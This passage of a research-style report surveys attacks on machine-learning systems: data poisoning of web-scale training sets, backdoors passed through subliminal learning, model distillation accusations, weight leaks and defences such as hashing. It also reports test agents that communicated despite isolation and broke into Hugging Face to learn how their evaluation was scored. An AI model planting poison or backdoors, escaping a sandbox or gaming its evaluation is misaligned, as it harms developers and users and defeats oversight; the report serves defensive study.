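The attacker has to know the target record, or something close to it, before training. The percentages are also per target. For efficiency, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 photographs at once, so eight copies of each came to 2,000 poisoned images alongside 25,000 ordinary ones. They got similar results with 50 targets.

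Poisoning reduces the computation the attacker needs. The strongest membership attacks usually train many surrogate models on similar data, 128 in these experiments, to learn what confidence to expect for each record. With 16 poisoned copies, a single confidence cut-off for all photographs worked nearly as well. A provider can respond by training with differential privacy, which provably limits the influence of any one record, even if other records are poisoned. A simpler measure, capping each example's loss, weakened the poisoning attack but had little effect on the attack without poisoning.

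### Traits that a copy inherits

A "student" model trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model can take on the teacher's traits as well as the skills its trainer wanted, even from data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor relied on such an effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which also uses lists of numbers. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it for such lists. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they ask the copy for its favourite animal, it often chooses cats.

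Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on a shared starting point. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

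$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from a different point, because its slopes are different. The argument also assumes small changes and access to the teacher's full outputs, and it doesn't establish how much of the trait transfers.

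In practice the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between independently initialised models. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers also removed it. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5-7B it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a small set of added ones, and when that set was too small or too large. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. After one training run, the model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in training, but 12.9% with no instructions.

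In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nevertheless found some transfer between different models. They trained many student models and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did.

| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
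|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All but the last row come from Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The medians include only successful students, so typical transfer between different models was even weaker than the medians. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's parameters, so add-ons alone do not explain the effect.

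A thief who trains an unrelated open model on a commercial chatbot's answers probably faces little risk from hidden traits, though the copy will still learn any traits that are visible in the answers. The risk is greater for a company that distils one version of its model into another, or for anyone who fine-tunes an open model on text from another version of the same model. An attacker could release a backdoored version of a popular open model and wait for others to generate training data with it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can pass to students this way.

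Reading the data will not reveal such a trait, and testing for it may not either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Using a different base model or paraphrasing the data seems more dependable.

### When a defence against one attack helps another

A provider who trains a model to resist adversarial examples may make it easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) trained classifiers to read house numbers, some with adversarial examples and some without. They then copied each classifier by sending it unrelated photographs and training a different network on the probabilities it returned.

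| Queries | Accuracy of the copy, ordinary original | Accuracy of the best copy, adversarially trained original |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 78.1% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 86.8% |

The last column gives the best of eight variants, but at 15,000 queries all eight were easier to copy than the ordinary model. By 50,000 queries the difference had nearly disappeared. Khaled and colleagues added ready-made adversarial examples to the training set, whereas the strongest defences generate new ones throughout training. Their defended models also lost no accuracy on ordinary images. Strongly robust models usually lose some, so the result may not apply to them.

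The copies inherited some of the originals' robustness, which makes them more useful for attacking other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made adversarial examples on four ordinary and four adversarially trained surrogates, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets correctly classified 48.1% of the examples from ordinary surrogates, but only 13.2% of those from adversarially trained surrogates. For ordinary targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this is because robust classifiers with different designs remain sensitive to similar changes, while ordinary classifiers have much less in common.

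A provider can still reasonably use adversarial training, but should also test the model against examples made on other robust models and should not assume that copying the model still takes the same number of queries.

### The spammer's attack as a sequence

The spammer from the first section can combine these methods, using what one step reveals to make the next one cheaper:

1. The spammer trains a surrogate on how the filter treats a few hundred varied messages.
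2. The spammer tries thousands of rewordings on the surrogate and sends only those that pass.
3. The surrogate also shows which words count most towards "legitimate", so the spammer can plant mail full of those words before the next retraining.
4. If the filter reports a confidence score, the spammer can plant mislabelled copies of a suspected message, such as a competitor's bid, and check after retraining whether the real one was in the data.
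5. A smaller provider that trains its own filter on the first one's verdicts copies the errors that the spammer planted.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because *Truth Serum* tested neural networks, whereas a filter that only counts words may give one message too little influence to detect. The experiments tested the links one at a time, mostly on images, so they don't show how often a whole sequence would succeed. Weekly retraining also forces the spammer to keep repeating the first step.

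A threat model for the filter should therefore state what the attacker could know after a week of ordinary use, as well as at the start. Even if the provider is confident that its parameters are secret, it should train a surrogate on a few hundred of the filter's answers and test how many rewordings developed against the surrogate get past the filter.

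## Measurements of how planted text reaches training sets

In laboratory studies of poisoning, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. A spammer can do nearly the same to a mail filter by sending mail. Poisoning a model trained on web data is harder, because the poison has to be on a page that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) visits and then get through several rounds of cleaning. Since 2023, a few studies have estimated how often that would work.

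### Buying a dataset's old web addresses

Many large image datasets contain web addresses instead of images, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the pictures. LAION-400M, which developers use to train models on pictures and captions, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and its users download the pictures themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that whoever controls an address can change the picture after the makers have seen it. Domain names also lapse when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them.

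"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a check of every domain in ten datasets to find which had expired and were for sale. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker who first bought the domains with the most images per dollar could control 0.01% of the dataset, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was exposed from the day it came out. An attacker could already have bought 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

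The buyer of a domain controls its pictures but not their captions in the dataset. To test whether that is enough to poison a model, Carlini and colleagues trained one on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 images hosted on purchasable domains and captioned with the word, and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. In six of the ten cases, the model gave that picture the target label. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe in nine cases out of ten. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset.

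The attack also works only if people keep downloading the pictures. The researchers bought six domains per dataset, returned an error to every visitor, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on the six domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this strict test, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month, and all the datasets together were downloaded more than 800 times.

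The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In the CC3M dataset, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. For LAION-400M, they could inspect only a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed images.

The proposed defence is to publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each picture with its address, so that the download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of all ten datasets, the makers of six, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

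Only some dataset makers have adopted this check, however. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes, and LAION-400M's makers left the check optional. They had a reason, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless purposes, which changes the hashes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available pictures to keep out a tiny number of poisoned ones. Some fingerprints still match after such edits, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches too. Neither method helps if a picture was already poisoned when the makers first collected it.

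### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes or hours. But datasets use copies of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule, and a malicious edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that this moment was easy to predict. Twice a month, several programs worked through the English articles in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day, and they kept almost the same pace each time. If the current copy starts at time $t_0$ and the previous one started at $t_0^{\text{prev}}$, the turn of article $i$ comes at about

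$$t_i \approx t_0 + \big(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\big)$$

An article that came up nine hours into the last copy will come up about nine hours into this one. Most predictions of this timing were accurate to within roughly 30 minutes. An attacker has to edit the article before it is copied, but editing too early gives volunteers time to undo the change. About a third of reversions took more than an hour. With the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have made it into the English copy. The figure was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3% in one.

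The researchers calculated these figures from Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits themselves. The figures don't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia. By these figures, an attacker targeting a single article would have about a 1 in 15 chance of getting an edit into a given copy, and could try again with the next copy two or three weeks later.

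Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from an edit made at a random time. The foundation could also hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release, which would cut the vandalism in the released copy by a factor of about five.

The copying system has changed since then. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now lists the old copies as deprecated and directs users to newer exports. These exports start on the 1st and 15th of each month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, where the foundation's engineers track their work. Another entry there describes a table of current article versions, updated daily, as an intermediate step for the exports. An attacker still knows roughly when to act, but the 6.5% figure applies to the older system.

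### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could plant text in the Common Crawl portion by having bots post comments on ordinary websites. The attacker in their study owns none of the sites and does not know which pages a developer will use.

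They estimated the chance that planted text ends up in the training set by multiplying the chances of passing three stages.

| Stage | How they estimated it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page takes comments | Searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 for signs of comment software | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | Replaced real comments in stored pages with planted ones, then ran the program that turns web pages into plain text | 71.9% |
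| The page survives filtering | Ran Dolma 3's public filters on the resulting text | 5.5% |

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The overall chance is therefore about 0.13%. The last stage combines three filters. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-only filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

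To land 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about

$$\frac{250}{0.00134} \approx 186{,}000$$

pages. That sounds laborious, but on 96.6% of those pages there is nowhere to comment, and a bot can move on at once. The attacker would actually post on about 6,300 pages.

This estimate leaves out several obstacles. To avoid harming anybody, Graf and colleagues posted no comments on live websites. They tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment software, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. Real sites often have spam filters and moderators, and in a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment software let people post without an account. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it doesn't account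 for the chance that the next crawl skips a page or arrives after a moderator has deleted the comment.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Whether a page passes seems to depend mainly on the text around the comment. If so, instead of choosing pages at random, an attacker would do better to look for long, well-written English pages, or to download an open corpus and comment on pages already in it. They did not test how much this would help.

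They suggest that developers remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added user text with more suspicion. Removing comments would block this route most directly, but would also remove honest discussion.

### Why advertisements did not work

Advertising networks also let outsiders who pay put text on thousands of websites without asking each site's owner. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement appears only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores pages without running their code.

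Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with it running. Most ad slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held an embedded page, whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers. About two thirds of that text was Google's automatic topic links, and the rest was stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.

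### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
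| A harmful answer | 70.0% |
| The trigger that accompanied the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting would therefore remove most gibberish backdoors. It is a much weaker defence against propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves a fluent claim. Triggers made of ordinary phrases might also survive rewriting more often than the artificial ones in this test.

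### How much of a planted preference remains

The researchers next tested whether such claims change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text preferred the first answer 52% to 55% of the time.

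The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of the training text. The later training, called instruction tuning, used example conversations without poison.

| Parameters | Increase before instruction tuning (percentage points) | Increase afterwards (percentage points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
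| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models learned the preference about as well as the small ones but kept much less of it. An increase of one to three points is hard to distinguish from noise because the test used only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of rivals. Planted text without labels marking question and answer is harder to filter, but its effect on the largest model disappeared after instruction tuning.

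Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their file-path backdoor, which worked better in larger models and survived all later training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those that reveal a preference, but rarely changes behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger. Some of the drop may also come from the test, because the tuned models received questions in a different format from the poisoned text.

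The amounts of poison were also larger than they look. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate tested, 0.001%, comes to about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the finished training set. By the researchers' survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments for that many to survive. The documents in the gibberish experiment were more than 30 times as long as these comments, so 250 comments would not necessarily have the same effect.

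### Planted pages in real crawls

Some opponents of AI run websites that feed crawlers machine-made nonsense or text with deliberate errors, and researchers can use these sites to check the simulations. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 and found 564 different documents from three such sites. Five other sites they checked had contributed nothing, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because it displayed its text only in a browser.

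They also looked for such pages in FineWeb, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. They searched the parts from two 2025 crawls, which together contain more than 443 million documents. Those crawls had collected 36 pages from one of the nonsense sites, and one of them was in FineWeb. When the researchers ran the site's archived pages through FineWeb's published filters, 3.0% passed, a rate that would leave about one page in 36. A single page is slight evidence, but it shows that text planted by outsiders can reach a released training set.

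Whether planted text survives depends heavily on which filters a developer uses. Zhang and colleagues ran text with deliberate errors through three public sets of filters and compared it with unfiltered web pages.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with deliberate errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The faulty text passed two of the three sets of filters more often than ordinary pages did, partly because most of the ordinary pages were not in English. Faulty program code passed a fourth set of filters 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, although about two thirds of the samples that people checked contained an error. These filters test a document's form, not whether it is true. For one kind of nonsense page, removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut the share that passed FineWeb's filters from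 91.9% to 16.4%.

The 5.5% in the comment study comes from Dolma 3's filters alone, so another developer's figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

### The private filters of commercial developers

Companies that sell language models do not publish what their crawlers collect or how they filter it, so the best outside evidence is indirect. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) had language models read known scam websites and write ordinary programming requests related to them. They gave these requests to four widely used models, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. The models could not search the web, so the addresses had to come from the requests or from the models themselves.

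They then kept 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Depending on the model, 12.9% to 47.3% of the requests produced a malicious address. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers had selected difficult requests. Copying from the request does not explain the results, because the rates were 13.8% to 48.8% on the 1,035 requests that did not name a scam site.

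Most likely, scam pages got through the companies' filters and the models memorised their addresses. A model might also make up a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. Chen and colleagues did not inspect the training data, so they could not rule this out in individual cases. The result concerns scam pages in general and does not show how often planted comments survive filtering. A company that strips out comments or rewrites most of its web text may face a far lower risk than the 0.13% estimate suggests, but outsiders cannot check which companies do this.

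## Reported attacks on deployed systems

Reports of real attacks show some of what attackers have done, beyond what experiments show is possible. How far anyone can check a report depends mostly on who made it. A company that accuses a rival of copying its model holds the logs and rarely publishes them. A prosecutor has to show evidence to a jury. Researchers who get past a commercial product can publish their method. Activists who plant false text often announce it but seldom learn whether it worked.

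### The accusations of copying

Model copying is the best documented of these attacks, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed account by a victim. The company accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude language models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and more than 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

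The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy paying customer could easily reach. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. The campaigns mainly targeted programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Some requests had Claude grade answers instead of writing them, so that its grades could be used to train another model.

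Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers got it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. The totals therefore depend on how well Anthropic separated the copying from those requests, and Anthropic has not published its method.

In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, but named no companies.

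In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

| Company | Anthropic's count, February | What the agencies alleged, September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Distilled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 to train R1 and V3 |
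| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Distilled the same four families from mid-2025, including for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for M2 |
| Alibaba | Not among the three | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 for Qwen |
| StepFun | Not among the three | Distilled Claude and GPT models in late 2025 and early 2026 for Step 4 |
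| Z.AI | Not among the three | Distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and data from Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |

All of this is functional extraction, and nobody in these accounts claims that the six companies obtained parameters. These attackers have bigger budgets and are more persistent than the attackers in most experiments. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

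### What the accusers published and what they kept back

Anthropic published the counts, the targeted skills, one approximate example of a prompt and the kinds of evidence it had used, including internet addresses, payment methods, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product plans. Anthropic withheld the logs, the metadata and the names, so outsiders can judge whether its reasoning is sensible but can't check it against the data.

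Even the logs would show only that a company collected answers, not that it trained a particular model on them. Examining the model may not help much, since the tests for copied models described earlier were unreliable.

The agencies gave more detail about who targeted which model, but some of it cannot be right as written. They said DeepSeek had distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But two of those models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and a third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September. R1 dates from January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and a longer period. The accusation may still be true, but the mistake is a reason not to treat every entry on the list as established fact.

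Their largest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies valued the answers but weak evidence of how much any model depends on them. In the spring, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favoured sanctions, had conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory, and that the debate rested on disclosures by the companies that distillation targeted. The advisory added a government's authority to those disclosures, but little that the public can check.

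The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and it competes with the companies it named. But false claims this specific would be risky because the accused could rebut them, and OpenAI and government agencies have made similar, partly independent complaints. Large-scale copying very likely took place. The exact volumes and the effect on each model are much less certain.

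### China's replies, and evidence from Chinese documents

After the April memorandum, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless. After the September advisory, another spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observed that the second reply did not address any of the allegations about individual companies or the account of how they routed their requests. None of the six companies responded when The Next Web reported on the advisory.

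The other answer is that there is nothing wrong with distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling it "essentially a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, including American ones. In an earlier statement answering US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note on that statement from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, remarks that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries do it widely.

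The ministry is right about the technique, since Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used. The dispute is about permission. A company that distils a Chinese model released for anyone to download may be within its licence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competitors, and the accounts in Anthropic's report were fraudulent. But breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the American developers face lawsuits over training on copyrighted work. That weakens their moral complaint but doesn't affect whether anyone copied their models.

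The most useful independent evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

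According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents showed Chinese military researchers training systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

These papers are public, and their writers had no reason to exaggerate the practice, which makes the flat denials hard to believe. But the papers do not document the covert part of the accusations, the networks of fraudulent accounts, or the training of the companies' flagship models.

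A research team considered the Shanghai project worthwhile with only 5,000 answers, so the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported for DeepSeek could matter even though they are the smallest of the three totals. Well-chosen answers to hard questions may help someone copy a model far more than millions of routine ones.

### How good the copies are

In the White House's April memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios conceded that models built by copying "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They do let foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he also argued that such models rest on fragile foundations because their makers depend on access that American companies may cut off.

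This fits the experiments, in which copies trained on ordinary answers usually remained weaker than the originals. It is also compatible with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work, since a developer can rely heavily on copied answers and still end up with a worse model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

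The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November release date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation. That suggests Z.AI depends on distillation, but the explanation comes from one anonymous person, and developers miss release dates for many reasons. In the same month, Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models several times as large.

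Better safeguards may harm honest customers. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would then give an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. In laboratory tests, most defences that altered answers hurt honest users more than the copier, which gives this objection some support. Anthropic has chosen a narrower measure. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning.

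### Stolen files and break-ins

Of the reported insider thefts, the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has been tested most thoroughly, because a court heard the evidence. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the prosecution's account. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

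A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October the United States nevertheless sanctioned Ding's company and four linked investment entities, and Beijing objected. Ding was then appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

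The trade secrets in this case concerned the chips and software that Google uses to run AI in its data centres, not a model's parameters, although the case is often mentioned alongside model theft. They would help somebody build the systems for training models but would not give them a copy of a finished model. The case is relevant to defenders because an employee with ordinary access moved the material out over nearly a year.

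Model weights have leaked too, again through people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the web. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Neither leak required the months of hidden transmission in Brown and colleagues' scenario. A company that shares its weights with partners has to trust their employees as well as its own.

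Intruders can also attack the platforms where developers store models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

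These findings establish an intrusion, but they do not show that the agents copied private models or tampered with hosted files. Copying a private model or dataset would break secrecy, but most files on such a platform are public. Replacing one of those public files would break its integrity and could affect everyone who downloads it afterwards. Publishers can guard against replacement by giving out a cryptographic hash of each file through a separate channel, as some dataset makers now do for pictures.

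The break-in also shows that an attacker may want something other than the model or the data. The attackers were a group of test agents looking for information about their own scores, and a defender whose threat model listed only rivals and criminals would have missed them.

### Poisoners who announce themselves

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. It began posting racist messages within a day, after users bombarded it with abuse. Some of its worst posts, however, only repeated what users had told it to repeat.

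More recent attackers have tried to poison training sets. In January 2026 *The Register*, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty material, such as code with subtle errors. A person behind it said that five people were taking part, some of them employees of large American AI companies, but the site could not verify this. The organisers want to damage AI systems, which they consider a threat to humanity. The attackers' goal is clear in this case, but it is uncertain whether the attack works.

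Such material can get through some filters. As described earlier, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that faulty code passed one public set of filters nearly as often as real code. The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from experiments with a single rare trigger, so it does not show that 250 faulty documents could ruin a model. Assorted errors in ordinary code have no common trigger, and huge amounts of correct code contradict each one, so the proportion of faulty code in the training data probably matters more here than the number of faulty documents.

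Members of a Reddit group, r/poison, have planted false stories for AI systems to pick up. When a chatbot repeats such a story, it has often just found the page in a web search and summarised it, and the model itself has not been poisoned. Google's AI search summaries repeated web content in this way in May 2024, when they recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently based on an old joke on Reddit.

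A page that a search tool reads can affect answers within hours, but its influence ends when the page disappears or the search tool stops using it. A page in the training set affects the model's parameters, and deleting it from the web afterwards does not change the finished model. A defender can easily tell the two apart by asking the same question with web search switched off, or by checking whether the story appeared after the model's training data ended, in which case the model cannot have learned it in training.

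Russian propaganda in chatbot answers shows how easily people confuse poisoned training data with poisoned search results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. The network had published millions of articles, and some commentators concluded that it had "groomed" the models through their training data. But several of the chatbots cited the network's articles directly, which suggests they found them through search. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network. These were mostly answers to obscure questions, for which there were few better pages to find.

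No public report has shown that planted web text damaged a commercial language model through its training. The nearest evidence is the scam web addresses that Chen and colleagues found in programs written by commercial models. But scammers put up the pages at those addresses to cheat people, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence a model.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

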